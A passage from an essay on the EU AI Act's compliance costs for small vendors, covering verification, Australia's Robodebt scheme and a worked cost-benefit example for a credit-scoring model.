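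The amendment's later deadlines help all companies, but only temporarily. Raposo complains that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". That is a little harsh, since waiting for standards could spare small vendors some expensive guesswork. But the criticism will be accurate if the standards are late again.

Verification can also help small vendors. A bank that can't judge the quality of a credit model will tend to buy from a company it has heard of. Independently confirmed error rates would give the bank a reason to consider an unknown vendor. Rules on moving data between systems could also help newcomers by making it easier to switch vendors, which reduces harm in Burnat and Davidson's model.

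I think fixed costs do favour large companies, but this is a better argument for cheap shared tools than for exempting small companies. Public test datasets, free templates and finished standards would reduce the fixed costs without lowering protection.

### The cost of not checking

Estimates of compliance costs leave out the harm done when nobody checks a system. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how large that harm can be. The government used an automated system that averaged people's yearly income over two-week periods and compared the result with what they had declared when claiming benefits. Someone who had worked for half the year and honestly claimed benefits for the other half could appear to have cheated.

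The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. In 2021 a court approved a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. Checking the averaged incomes against a few hundred people's payslips would have revealed the error at a tiny fraction of that cost. Checking alone might not have been enough, though, because officials went ahead despite warnings that the method was legally doubtful.

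Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so the AI Act probably wouldn't have covered it. It is also an extreme case, so it doesn't show how often unchecked systems fail.

Suppose the vendor of the credit model starts with no verification in place and spends €290,000 in the first year and €71,000 in each later year. Its checks lead it to add rent payments to the data, and the bank then wrongly refuses 160 recent immigrants a year instead of 320. If each wrongly refused person would have paid €800 more to borrow elsewhere, the change saves applicants €128,000 a year. Total savings would exceed total costs during the fourth year if one bank used the model, or in the first year if five banks of the same size did.

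The result depends heavily on the €800 figure and assumes that the vendor wouldn't have made the correction without verification, though a careful vendor might have. It also leaves out people who couldn't borrow at all, and the unfairness of refusing someone because their credit history is short. Still, the vendor pays for the checks while rejected applicants receive most of the benefit, so a vendor that considers only its profits might skip checks that are worth their cost to society.
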